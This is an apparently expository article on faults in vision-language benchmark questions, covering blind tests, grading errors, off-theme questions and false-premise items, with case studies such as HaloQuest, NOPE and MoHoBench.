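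A correct key can also lead to wrong marks if the judge is too literal. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study of text-only tests, treats grading faults as a separate category from ambiguous questions and wrong keys. Its example is a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". The effect can be large in visual tests with short written answers. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) applied a model judge to answers that official scoring had marked wrong. The judge accepted 28% to 48% of them on ST-VQA, a test about text in photographs, depending on the tested model, but at most 4% on the machine-written part of ChartQA.

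Those figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The judge received only text, so it could not check a differently worded answer against the image. It also reviewed only answers marked wrong, so its corrections could only raise scores. Still, a developer who finds an answer marked wrong should compare its meaning with the key before attributing the error to the tested model or the generator.

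### The blind test

To check whether questions need their images, researchers usually run a blind test, in which they give a model only the question and any options and compare its accuracy with chance. According to *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), Goyal and colleagues established in 2017 that the wording of visual questions often hints at the answers, and two projects in 2024 found that models without images scored far above chance on multiple-choice tests.

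Blind accuracy needs some conversion before it shows how many items leak. Suppose that a share $g$ of the items give the answer away and that the model guesses at random on the rest. If chance accuracy is $c$, blind accuracy is

$$b = g + (1-g)c, \quad \text{so} \quad g = \frac{b-c}{1-c}.$$

For example, GPT-4o scored about 60% blind on AutoBench-V's hard basic-understanding items, before the examiners improved the wrong options. With four options, $c$ is 0.25, so about 47% of those items were solvable from the text. This is surely a simplification, since many items give a partial hint and few give the whole answer. When GPT-4o later took the hard questions with the pictures and the improved options, it scored only 41%, which is lower than its blind score on the old options.

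People also write visual questions that can be answered without the image. Yuan and colleagues gave five models only the text of established benchmark items, with eight attempts at each. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. They attribute these scores to wording or options that leave only one plausible answer, and to questions about facts the models already know. They removed yes/no items with text-only accuracy above 80% and other items with text-only accuracy above 50%, a total of 40.7% of the collection.

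Repeated attempts matter because a model can answer a question correctly once by luck. A model guessing at random between two answers has a seven in eight chance of being right at least once in three attempts, but only a one in eight chance of being right all three times. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, a blind model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts. For instance, it correctly guessed that a rower had passed behind another boat, then changed its answer on the next two attempts. Other questions give away the answer in their wording. When asked what had recently created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, the model described a flash flood with uprooted trees, although it had never seen the channel.

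Blind tests work only if the model guesses. Tong and colleagues replaced every HumbleBench picture with random noise. Qwen2.5-VL answered "None of the above" on 90.5% of the questions, a sensible answer to noise, but this left few guesses to show whether the wording gave away the answers. VILA1.5 rarely chose that option and matched the original key on 40.6% of the questions, about twice the 20% expected by chance. By the formula above, roughly a quarter of the items were guessable, which is consistent with the checklist not including image-dependence.

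Some leaks come from the options or from the layout of the whole test. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. Someone checking those items one by one would have found nothing wrong. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test, adds a control in which models see the image and the options but not the question. This reveals a fault that removing the image would not. If the options for the kitchen photograph are a kettle, a candle, a toaster and a heater, a model can pick the kettle without knowing the question.

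Passing a blind test also doesn't prove that a question requires a model to look at the right part of the picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked models yes/no questions about whether an object was present. Without any image, the models fell to about chance, so the questions as a set depend on the image. The team then blacked out the object's exact pixels in pictures that contained it. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the intact pictures.

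The outline of the black patch may have helped the model, since the rate fell to 74% when the patch was a plain rectangle. But when Lan and colleagues had an image model replace the object with something unrelated, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" in 35% of cases. A model can evidently infer a good deal from the rest of the scene. Developers who want to test whether a model looks closely should therefore check whether its answer changes when they hide only the relevant part of each picture, as well as when they hide the whole picture.

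### Moods, intentions and hidden objects

Some themes make it hard to write a question with only one right answer. Cheng and colleagues' criteria rule out subjective interpretation, which would exclude most questions about mood, but Bao and colleagues made mood one of their five themes and included intentions under reasoning. One of their published items shows a smiling magician. They interpret the smile as a sign of confidence and count "calm" and "scheming" as errors, but people also smile when they are calm. In another item, a woman holds an ice cream near an excited girl, and the keyed answer is correct only if the woman is about to hand it over. That is the most likely reading, but a still picture cannot show which way the ice cream is moving.

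Some such questions should be allowed, since people often agree about the moods and intentions they see in pictures. If nearly everyone who answers independently chooses the same option, the item has one right answer for practical purposes. The question should also ask what is most likely rather than what is true. "What is the girl probably hoping for?" is a fair question about the ice cream picture, but "What will happen next?" is not.

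The wrong options are then difficult to choose. Moving them further from the truth makes people agree more on the answer, but also makes it easier to guess. GPT-4V's question about the glasses is too easy to guess because the alternatives to a formal meeting are a picnic and a fast food lunch. For questions about moods and intentions, developers need to measure human agreement and blind accuracy together, because improving one can easily worsen the other.

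Partly hidden objects are easier to deal with, because careful wording often helps. A fourth orange could be behind the kettle, so "How many oranges are there?" has no certain answer, but "How many oranges can you see?" does. "Is the cable damaged?" becomes answerable if it is limited to the visible part. Such rewording would not have fixed the umbrella question, which already asked what "can be seen", because the doubt was about what the small objects were. That problem requires a sharper picture or a different question.

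Many teams delete doubtful cases. HumbleBench's checkers removed any item whose answer they could not confirm with confidence, and Lin and colleagues left out small and secondary objects. Both policies make the answer keys more trustworthy, but they also remove many of the scenes in which seeing is hardest. A high score on the remaining items is therefore weak evidence of how well a model copes with clutter, distance or poor light.

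## Questions that miss the theme of the test

An off-theme question fits the image but does not test the intended theme. It can be clear and have a correct answer key, so a checker who looks only for mistakes will pass it. There are three kinds. Each example below is one a model could write when asked for a question about fire hazards in the kitchen photograph.

- The question tests another ability. "Is the kettle to the left of the board?" tests spatial relations.
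- The question has the theme only in its wording. "A fire inspector walks into this kitchen. What fruit does she see on the board?" mentions fire safety, but a model only has to recognize oranges.
- The question is so generic that it fits any image. "What is the main object in this picture?" has no particular connection with fire.

To find questions that test another ability, a developer can ask someone who does not know the intended theme to name the ability each question needs. To find questions with the theme only in their wording, the developer can delete the words about the theme and see whether the answer or difficulty changes. The question about the fruit, for example, has the same answer and is just as easy without the inspector. To find generic questions, the developer can check whether each question still makes sense next to an unrelated picture. This check can mislead, because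 a question such as "Could anything in this picture start a fire?" fits any photograph but is clearly about fire hazards.

Some questions test two abilities at once. "How many things on this counter could catch fire?" requires both counting and recognizing hazards. It still fits a test of hazard recognition as long as recognizing the hazards is the hard part. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. It reports that its six tasks overlap and classifies each question by the main skill needed.

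Models seem better at mentioning a skill in a question than at testing it. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) used GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash to write text-only maths questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each request specified a skill, a difficulty and a cognitive level. The same two models then scored the new questions and official SAT questions on 24 criteria. The new questions had slightly higher average scores, and their grammar and answer options were consistently good. The persistent gaps were in how deeply they tested the skill, how much thinking they required and how well they matched the requested difficulty and labels. These results are only suggestive, because no students took the questions and the models that scored the new questions had also written them.

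### Why generators drift from the theme

One cause is that models tend to describe what they see. Kasoura and colleagues observed this drift towards captions in a small model, with seven billion parameters, but did not measure how often it happened. The tendency would explain many generic questions, because the easiest way to turn a caption into a question is to ask what the picture shows.

Older systems also wrote generic questions. In *Guiding Visual Question Generation*, Vedd, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained models to write questions about photographs, with and without guidance on what to ask. The version given only the image wrote questions such as "what is the man doing?" and "is this a busy street?" People judged 95.9% of its questions natural, a higher share than for any guided version. Vedd and colleagues attributed this to its tendency to ask easy, generic questions. Reviewers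 who check only whether a question reads well will therefore tend to favour generic ones.

Developers also assign themes without looking at the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), a test of models that act as judges, used Gemini-2.5-Pro to write three questions about each image. The images came from 29 existing benchmarks, and the questions matched their broad subjects, so medical scans, for example, got medical questions. But a program chose the narrower task for each question at random, so the task might not suit the particular picture.

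Lee and colleagues randomized the tasks partly to prevent repetition, which also causes off-theme questions. The kitchen photograph supports perhaps two or three good questions about fire. If a generator has to write ten, it must either repeat itself or ask about something unrelated to fire, such as the oranges. Randomizing the tasks reduces repetition but makes it more likely that a task will not suit the image.

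Example questions in the prompt can also cause a generator to miss the theme. *From Memorization to Creation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-only questions for teaching, shows a case in which the model reused much of the wording of an expert's example but strayed from its assigned topic. A developer who illustrates "fire hazards" with a question about a candle may get a series of questions about candles, whatever the photographs show.

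### When no good question is possible

Suppose that a photograph shows three oranges on a white table and nothing else, and the theme is still fire hazards. The following argument suggests that even a perfectly competent generator would then write a bad question:

1. The developer fixes the theme before the generator sees the image.
2. The image shows nothing that bears on the theme.
3. The prompt demands a question and gives the generator no way to decline.
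4. A question can test the theme on this image only by asking about something that bears on the theme.

The generator must therefore either drop the theme, which produces an off-theme question, or invent something that is not in the image, which produces an absent-element question. Better image recognition would not help, since the generator may already correctly detect that there are only oranges.

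Vedd and colleagues ran an early test of how a model handles requests that do not suit the image. Their guided model received two objects and a category for the expected answer, such as "count", "animal" or "food", all chosen at random. For a picture of a kitchen with no animal in it, the category "animal" and the objects "door" and "wall" produced "what is the only colorful object on the wall?" For a picture of flowers, the category "food" produced "what is the red and white item?"

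In both cases the model dropped the category and asked about something else. The published examples cover only six pictures with two questions each, too few to estimate how often this happens. In a separate experiment, people judged 77.6% of the guided model's questions relevant to the image, but they did not judge relevance to the category. Current models follow instructions much better, so they may be more inclined to keep the theme and invent an object, but these examples can't show whether they do.

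#### Three objections

The most serious objection to this argument is that the generator can ask whether the theme's subject appears in the picture. For example, "Is there a naked flame in this picture?", with "no" as the correct answer, fits the theme and assumes nothing false about the picture. This refutes the argument's fourth premise, so a fixed theme does not always force an error.

Asking whether an image contains the theme, such as a flame, is only a partial solution. If these questions are used only with images that lack a flame, a model can get full marks by always answering "no", so the developer also needs to include images that contain one. The questions also test whether a model notices a flame, not whether it can judge that a flame is too close to a curtain. And they work poorly for themes that are not visible objects. "Does anyone here hold a mistaken belief?" assumes nothing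 false about a group photograph, but the photograph will rarely show the answer.

A developer can also let the generator refuse to write a question when an image is unsuitable, as Wu and colleagues did. Even if the generator recognizes every unsuitable image, the theme then gets fewer questions, and they come from the scenes where it is easiest to see. Lee and colleagues used a weaker remedy, in which people chose the best of the three questions and rejected it if it was still faulty. This helps when one question is faulty, but not when the task does not suit the picture, because then all three are likely to be bad.

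The best remedy is probably for developers to choose the theme first and then find or draw suitable images, but an image that suits a broad theme may not suit every task within it. A hundred photographs of kitchens with lit hobs would suit "fire hazards", but if none showed a damaged cable, a model asked for a question about electrical faults would still lack a suitable image.

Some developers set no theme in advance, so no question can miss it. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) generates the questions first and keeps the valid ones. A model then lists the skills each question requires, and a program groups these skills into broader categories. This approach suits a search for unknown weaknesses, but a developer who needs fifty questions about fire hazards may get far fewer. Questions can also still end up in the wrong category, because the model may list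 the wrong skills.

### Matching mental-state tasks to photographs

*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, a benchmark paper from December 2025, shows how much careful image selection helps. People searched three existing collections for pictures in which a viewer could interpret a mental state or social situation, see relationships or roles, recognize a specific cultural setting, and see emotion in faces or posture. Only 394 pictures met all four criteria.

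These criteria suit the broad theme, but the six tasks need more specific content. One task is about people who break a social norm, another about irony and hints, and another about false beliefs. A photograph of a happy wedding can meet all four criteria even if nobody in it is breaking a norm, being ironic or holding a false belief. The prompt still required GPT-4.1 to return "exactly one question" for the given task and level, with no option to decline. It also required four answers, and the wrong ones had to be near misses, which left little room for a simple question about whether something was present.

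GPT-4.1 also had the option of putting the missing element into the question. The benchmark does this by design for false beliefs, where the picture shows the real situation and the text states what one of the people does not know. For the kitchen photograph, a question might begin, "The cook believes that this kettle switches itself off, but it does not." This keeps the theme without implying that the picture shows the belief. The drawback is that the text now supplies much of the information that the picture was supposed to supply.

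Without the pictures, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 90% to 95% of the questions correctly, and adding the pictures raised their scores by at most 2.5 points. The paper's explanation is that reviewers had removed undignified portrayals, so the correct answers tended to be positive, and the models picked the most pleasant option. If so, many questions mentioned the theme without testing it, since a model could answer them without working out what anyone thought. However, some models may have reasoned properly from the text, and the older Qwen-VL-Chat gained 19 to 23 points from the pictures.

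#### What the rejected questions show

The benchmark lost 28% of its initial questions before reaching the final 5,095, but this figure is not the rate of off-theme questions. A table in the paper rules out some combinations of task and level. For example, it allows reasoning about several people's minds only at the highest level. With one question for each of the 13 remaining combinations, the 394 pictures would give 5,122 questions. The reported initial total is instead 18 per picture, and the paper does not explain the extra five.

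If these five were for combinations that the table rules out, they would account for 1,970 of the 1,997 discarded questions, leaving only 27 that reviewers and automatic checks rejected for other reasons. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the numbers closely. The share that failed because the task did not suit the picture could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 28%.

Two reviewers with a background in cultural studies read every question for clarity and relevance, after 40 hours of preparation. Two doctoral researchers settled doubtful cases and made sure that the questions they kept matched the intended task and level. The paper gives only one total for all rejections, so the number rejected for missing the theme is unknown. In a later check of 533 questions, raters judged whether each had the right level of complexity, but not whether it tested the right task.

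### Themes lost in rewording

A model can also miss the theme of a test when no picture is involved. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, started with 500 question templates, such as "What is the most popular summer sport in {country}?" GPT-4o removed those whose answers cannot be pictured, such as dates and ages, and kept 320. It then reworded each one so that the country became the answer. In the reworded question "In which country/region is running the most popular summer sport?", a picture could now replace the name of the sport.

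Three annotators compared the new templates with the originals, and a majority rejected 39 of the 320 (12.2%). One original asked about family-related holidays in a country. GPT-4o changed it to "During which occasion is {answer} celebrated?", which no longer mentions families or asks for a country. The question is also circular when the answer is Christmas. GPT-4o produced the same wording from a template about the most famous religious holiday, so two different themes became one generic question.

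These templates show that a model can lose a theme even when nothing forces it to. GPT-4o was working only with text and could have kept the words "most associated with family", as the team did when they corrected the template by hand. Tan and colleagues report that the rejected templates often had altered meanings or bad grammar, and the 12.2% counts both together, so it doesn't measure lost themes alone. One of their examples, about universities known for their sports teams, keeps its topic but garbles the question.

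An error in a template is also more serious than one in a single question, because the 313 templates the team eventually used produced 21,782 questions in each format, or about 70 per template. Checking the templates before filling them in therefore saved a lot of work.

The filter for topics that can be pictured was useful, but it let through a question about where Iranian families go, with the answer "north". The image generator drew a family in a forest, and all three annotators rejected the picture because the scene could have been almost anywhere.

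### Counting off-theme questions separately

Separate counts of off-theme visual questions are hard to find. Reviewers who look for them often record them together with other faults. Lee and colleagues' reviewers had to fail any question that conflicted with the image, could be answered without it, strayed from the specified domain or had no answer. All four faults received the same "fail" label, so a developer cannot tell from it whether to change the themes, the images or the generator.

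The text-only study by Wang and colleagues comes closer. It covers 20,700 questions from six models, each with an intended topic and one of six cognitive levels, from remembering (1) to creating (6). Three OpenAI models first vote on whether a question is readable, answerable and different enough from the example. Only questions that pass go on to a check of whether they match the intended level and topic. For $N$ usable questions, the share with the right level is

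$$\text{match rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if question $i$ has the intended level and 0 if it does not. A second measure is the average distance between the intended and actual levels. If 80 of 100 usable questions match, 15 are one level off and 5 are three levels off, the match rate is 0.80 and the average distance is 0.30.

The same order of checks would work for images. Reviewers would first remove questions that are unclear, unanswerable or wrong about the picture, then count how many of the rest test the intended theme. The distance measure would not apply, because counting does not rank above or below spatial relations.

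Such a count is reliable only if the labels are accurate. For the computer science questions, Wang and colleagues took the intended levels from a list of verbs, so an original question could count as "analyse" because of its wording, regardless of the thinking it required. If the people or models judging visual questions also rely on wording, they will accept the question about the fire inspector and the fruit.

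## Questions about things that are not in the image

The kitchen photograph shows no pan. "Is there a pan?" has a right answer, which is "no". "What colour is the pan?" has none, because "black", "red" and every other colour imply that there is a pan. A question presupposes a statement if every direct answer to the question implies that statement. In symbols, if $A(q)$ is the set of direct answers to a question $q$, then $q$ presupposes $p$ when

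$$a \text{ implies } p \quad \text{for every } a \in A(q).$$

If $p$ is false, every answer in $A(q)$ is false as well, so none of them can serve as the answer key.

A yes/no question can have the same fault. "Is the pan on the hob unattended?" presupposes a pan and a hob, since most readers would take "yes" to mean that nobody is watching the pan and "no" to mean that somebody is. If the image shows no pan, "no" is a bad key because it is correct only on the unusual reading that a missing pan cannot be unattended. "How many pans are there?" is safe because "zero" is a direct answer that does not imply a pan.

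Models are much worse at rejecting a false premise than at answering a direct question about the same object. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 258 photographs. For each one, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus chose a visible object and an absent lookalike, such as a newspaper and a magazine. When asked directly whether the lookalike was in the picture, models were right 77.8% of the time. When a question assumed the lookalike was there, for instance by asking which side of the picture it was on, they rejected the premise only 43.5% of the time. Both figures are averages over ten models. The team also ran five of them in a reasoning mode, which lowered their average on the second kind of question from 60.9% to 40.2%.

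The resemblance also affected scores. When the absent objects in the same kind of question were chosen at random, the average was 72.8%. Qwen3.5-Plus had the best score on the lookalikes (74.8% without reasoning), but it had also chosen them, so some of its lead may be due to self-bias.

Questions about absent objects can also mislead people. Wang and colleagues cite the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who found in 1975 that when a question assumed the presence of an object that wasn't there, people were more likely to report later that they had seen it.

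Models may accept false premises partly because of how they are trained. Shen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Describe, Don't Ask* that developers often train models on machine-written questions about details that are always present in the image. A model trained this way becomes prone to giving a definite answer even when the object is missing. They replaced these questions with general requests to describe part of an image, and report that the resulting model was less easily misled by questions about absent objects.

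### Missing objects, attributes and relations

A question can presuppose an object, an attribute or a relation that the image does not show. For example, if the kettle in a photograph is bare steel, a question about the color of its paint presupposes an attribute that the kettle lacks.

| What is missing | Question | What the photograph shows | A tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object | "What colour is the pan?" | No pan | "Black" |
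| An attribute | "What is next to the red kettle?" | A steel kettle | "The chopping board" |
| A relation | "Is the orange on top of the kettle peeled?" | Three oranges, all on the board | "No" |

Missing attributes and relations are harder to notice from scores than missing objects. If a question asks what is next to the red kettle and the only kettle in the image is not red, a model can ignore "red" and still match the answer key. Deleting "red" would make this question valid, but the question about the pan can't be fixed this way because the pan itself is not in the image.

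*Ground-V* (Zong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately includes faulty requests in the same three categories. It is a dataset for models that mark the pixels of whatever a user asks for, and a model passes a faulty request by marking no pixels. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote these requests from photographs with lists of labelled objects, inventing things that were not there. For a picture of a child sitting beside a sleeping horse, one prompt gives the example "Child who is riding the horse". The prompt for attributes let Claude answer "Unknown" if it could not come up with anything realistic.

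A request about something meant to be absent from the image is faulty if that thing is in the image. For the test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first reviewed the requests and rewrote those it found incorrect. Two people then independently checked each request, choosing "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the team kept only those that both had marked "yes". In random audits, a third person agreed with these shared "yes" answers more than 95% of the time.

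The review removed 23.1% of the test data as erroneous or unsure. That figure covers all five parts of Ground-V, so it is not an error rate for absent things. In the other four parts, annotators could reject an item because an object's outline was off by more than 5% of the object's size. The published count for the part on absent things is exactly 15,000 requests, three for each of 5,000 images, so either the count predates the review or the team replaced the requests it rejected. Either way, the share of Claude's "absent" things that were actually present is unknown.

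### Where the missing things come from

A generator may invent an object that usually accompanies something in the image. Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) note in *HaloQuest* that models learn which things tend to occur together, so a keyboard in a picture can lead a model to mention a mouse or a monitor that isn't there. A kitchen counter can likewise lead it to mention a hob. Setting a fixed theme for the questions makes invention more likely.

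Text about an image can also mention things that the image doesn't show, which is a particular problem with paintings. *VQArt-Bench* (Alfarano, Venturoli and Negueruela del Castillo, 2025) used a language model to write questions about artworks from Wikipedia articles. Such articles describe the picture, but they also cover the artist's life, historical background and other works. If an article compares a portrait with an earlier one that included a dog, a generator may write a question about what the dog is doing.

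The team therefore had a language model extract only the sentences about what was visible in the work itself. Showing the model the picture might have helped it decide, but sometimes led it to add descriptions that weren't in the text, so the team used the text alone and left any errors in the selection to later checks. The next model proposed topics for questions and was especially likely to invent facts to support them. Alfarano and colleagues made it quote the shortest passage that contained the answer to each question. This prevents free invention, but the quotation proves only that the article mentions something, so it wouldn't reveal an error made in the first step. Two more models wrote the question and its options, and a last one judged the result.

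Expert annotators then reviewed a random 25% of the questions and found that over 98% were free of hallucination, meaning they were factually grounded in the image. If the same rate held for all 14,463 questions in the finished test, fewer than 290 would have this fault. That is a good result for a generator working from text in 2025, though the pipeline description does not name the model. The rate covers only invented content, not the other conditions a valid question must meet.

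Older programs, which had no expectations about scenes, made similar mistakes. Alfarano and colleagues give an example from AQUA, an art test that a program built by filling in templates. The question asks what animal is on a shirt, but the picture has no such animal. The program had misread the text about the painting.

A third cause is that, when a developer generates the picture from a description, the image generator may leave something out, so a question that matches the description may not match the picture. To measure how much of a description ended up in the picture, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, turned 1,060 descriptions into simple questions about each requested detail and had people answer them for pictures from three image generators. The average scores were 59.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 63.1% for a version of Google's Muse and 66.2% for a version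 of Google's Imagen. For descriptions made up of relations, such as "chair next to table", the scores were only 27% to 33%.

Image generators have improved greatly since 2023, and some of the descriptions were deliberately hard, with unusual poses or written text. Some details were matters of taste, such as whether a city was "highly detailed". Even so, the scores are a good reason to check a question written from a description against the finished picture. Using a model for that check may not be enough. When Google's PaLI answered the same questions instead of people, the scores rose to between 80% and 84%, so it evidently accepted many details that people could not find.

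### Asking about the premise first

Cho and colleagues also introduced a simple rule for avoiding questions with false premises. They wanted to measure how well a picture matched its description, which earlier systems did with lists of unconnected questions. With such a list, a model could answer that the picture had no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue.

Their method has three steps, each carried out by a language model with worked examples:

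1. It splits the description into the smallest statements that someone could check against the picture. "A blue motorcycle" becomes "there is a motorcycle" and "the motorcycle is blue".
2. It turns each statement into a yes/no question.
3. It records which questions depend on which. The question about the colour depends on the question about whether there is a motorcycle, which is its parent.

If $\mathrm{Pa}(q)$ is the set of parents of a question $q$, the rule is

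$$\text{ask } q \text{ only if every question in } \mathrm{Pa}(q) \text{ received the answer "yes"}.$$

When the answer to a parent question is "no", the program skips every question that depends on it. This rule works only if each question tests one small statement. If the question is "Is there a blue motorcycle?", "no" could mean that the motorcycle is red or that there isn't one, so the program could not tell whether a further question about the motorcycle would make sense.

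The same rule can screen the questions in a visual test. "Is the pan on the hob unattended?" assumes that there is a pan, that there is a hob, and that the pan is on the hob. A checker first asks whether there is a pan. If the answer is "no", the developer drops the question without anyone having to decide whether the pan is unattended. Checking the premises this way is better than having a model try to answer the original question. In PVFH-Bench, models were far more likely to notice that a lookalike was absent when the question was about whether it was present.

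Those results also allow a rough estimate of how many valid questions the rule would discard and how many invalid ones it would miss. Models recognized 97.4% of the visible objects. If a valid question has three premises and a checker confirms each independently with that reliability, the question survives with a probability of $0.974^3$, or about 92%, so the developer loses about 8% of such questions. Models also wrongly accepted about 22% of the absent lookalikes, so roughly that share of questions about lookalikes would get through. The checker would catch ordinary invented objects more easily, since they are usually less confusing than lookalikes.

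A premise can be checked only if it has been listed. Three experts judged all the recorded dependencies for 30 descriptions to be valid, and an automatic check of 160 descriptions found 99% valid. Both checks covered only dependencies that the model had recorded, so they could not reveal any that it had left out. Some premises are easy to overlook because they come from small words such as "still". "Is the kettle still switched on?" presupposes that the kettle was on earlier, which a single photograph cannot show. Splitting the question into objects, attributes and relations would probably miss this premise.

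### When the absence is deliberate

If an image contains no pan, "What colour is the pan?" can fairly test whether a model notices the false premise, as long as the answer key is "there is no pan" rather than "black". A valid item can therefore have a false premise, but only if somebody has confirmed that the premise is false and the key says so. The model also needs a way to object, so a multiple-choice version that offers only four colours would be unfair whatever the developer intended.

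A developer who finds an accidental absent-element question could therefore keep the question and change its key, but it would then test a different ability. With the key "there is no pan", the question about the unattended pan tests whether a model notices what is missing, and a correct answer is weak evidence that the model recognizes fire hazards.

*VISREAS*, by Akter, Lee and colleagues (2024), shows how a program can produce such questions in bulk. The program starts from labelled objects and relations in real photographs and either adds an object that isn't in the picture or changes a relation, for example from "apple to the left of knife" to "apple to the right of knife". It then works through the question step by step, and if any step finds nothing, the key becomes "the question itself is problematic". This is close to the dependency rule, except that the program keeps the question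 and changes the key. As with any method that relies on labels, missing labels cause errors, here by making the program mark a good question as problematic.

Developers can also make sure that an object is absent by deleting it from the image. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes tests that do this and then ask about the deleted object. The rest of the scene still suggests the object, which makes the question hard, and developers don't have to rely on labels to know that it is gone. The edit also has to remove traces such as a shadow or reflection, which would give the model a reason to think that the object was there.

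#### NOPE: questions whose answer is "nothing"

Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing visual datasets had an answer such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". They had ChatGPT write more such questions from captions and object labels, and compared two methods.

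In one method, ChatGPT received a caption, a question word and the desired answer, and had to write a suitable question in a single step. In the other, ChatGPT first listed objects that would suit the scene but were not mentioned in the caption. A program then put these objects into question templates written by people, and ChatGPT reworded the result. Three annotators judged 150 questions from each method and accepted about 50% from the first and 92% from the second.

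With the first method, 12% of the questions ChatGPT wrote were about an object that was in the picture, even though the caption mentioned it. Another 14% named no object, such as "What is not included in this image?" Splitting the task helped because ChatGPT no longer had to choose an absent object and write a question about it at the same time. Some questions may still be invalid, because an object that the caption doesn't mention may be in the picture. If 8% of the 29,500 finished questions were invalid, that would be about 2,400.

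All ten models in the study scored below 10% on questions with negative answers. The models dated from 2023, and the scoring was harsh. Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge that if the expected answer to "Where is the spoon in the picture?" is "Nowhere", a model that answers "There is no spoon in the picture" gets no credit. That is the best possible reply, so the scoring penalised the behaviour the test was meant to reward. The results don't show how much of the failure was due to the scoring method.

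Models did better on questions about numbers and people than on those about colours, objects and places. Lovenia and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range of usual answers. Another possible explanation is that "What colour is the pan?" presupposes that there is a pan, which makes "none" a strange answer, whereas "zero" and "nobody" are ordinary answers to "How many?" and "Who?"

#### HaloQuest: false premises in free text

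HaloQuest avoids the problem with the spoon by letting models answer freely. A judge model, Google's Gemini, extracts the main point of the reply and of the answer key, then checks whether they match. It would presumably count "Nowhere" and "There is no spoon" as the same answer. Its verdicts matched those of people 95.3% of the time.

The test has 7,748 questions about real and machine-made pictures: 3,002 have a false premise, 1,590 lack the context needed for an answer, and 3,156 have an answer that is hard to see. People wrote some of the questions. For others, GPT-4 and a smaller vision model produced a long and unreliable description of the picture, which a model split into single statements, such as "The dog is holding newspaper pages on its back as a cape". People marked each statement true or false, and a language model used the marked statement to write a question and its answer.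 Errors in the description were useful because a statement marked false could become the false premise of a question with a reliable answer.

Annotators then reviewed the questions alongside answers from strong models, dropped or revised questions that were too easy, and flagged ambiguous answers. In 2024, human raters accepted 80.4% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to the questions with false premises, 68.5% of GPT-4o's and 2.3% of those from a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemini and GPT-4o answered only questions about pictures without people, but LLaVA's score is too far below theirs for that to be the main explanation.

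Noticing a false premise is also a separate skill from answering visually difficult questions. Gemini scored 57.3% on the difficult questions, well below its score on false premises, while LLaVA scored 30.6% on the difficult questions, well above its score on false premises. A single score for the whole test would not show these differences.

### MoHoBench and the meaning of a refusal

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, built a larger test from questions that nobody can answer from the picture. Only one of its four types is about absent things:

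- Context-dependent questions (3,122) need information from outside the picture, such as why a group of elephants has gathered by the water.
- False-premise questions (2,623) contradict the picture, for example by placing those elephants in a blizzard on a snowy tundra.
- Subjective or philosophical questions (3,983) ask for opinions or moral judgments.
- Vague questions (2,430) do not make clear what they refer to, as when a question mentions only "the thing".

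The pictures came from HaloQuest and from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B and QVQ-72B-Preview each wrote one question of every type for every picture, which gave nearly 800,000 candidates. The prompt contained a definition of the question type and three examples. The model had to describe the picture, write the question and explain why nobody could answer it.

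Two filters followed. First, the four generators and Meta's Llama-3.2-90B were given the questions, and the team kept a question only if at least three of the five models attempted an answer instead of refusing. Then o1 checked whether each remaining question fitted the definition of its type. Over 80,000 questions passed. From these, the team chose 2,334 pictures that had questions of all four types and kept only questions of 5 to 45 words, which left 12,158, or about 1.5% of the candidates. Most of the excluded questions were not invalid. Many were dropped because too few models attempted an answer, and about 70,000 passed both filters but were left out of the final selection.

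The first filter keeps questions that are labeled unanswerable but that the picture does answer, because most models will answer them and the questions then pass. Selecting hard questions keeps wrong answer keys in a similar way. Only o1's check could have caught these mistakes, and o1 had written some of the questions itself.

People checked very few of the resulting questions. Co-authors rated 100 questions on 25 pictures from 1 to 3 on three criteria. The average was 2.63 for rationality (whether the question was truly unanswerable and fitted its type), 2.32 for novelty and 2.88 for diversity. The rationality average implies that between about 19% and 37% of those ratings were below 3, depending on how many were 1 and how many were 2. The ratings don't show how many questions were invalid, nor do they prove that nearly all were valid.

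Zhu and colleagues then gave the test to 28 models and measured the refusal rate,

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{number of replies that refuse}}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

OpenAI's o3-mini classified replies as refusals or non-refusals. Refusals included objections such as "the image does not depict a blizzard" and replies that called a question complex without answering it. Refusal rates averaged 21.3% and ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B.

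The average is less alarming than it looks, because the filter made a low figure likely. A question survived only if at most two of the five filtering models had refused it, so those models' average refusal rate on the final questions was at most 40% before the test began. All five were also among the 28 models tested. Had the team kept the easier questions, the average would have been higher.

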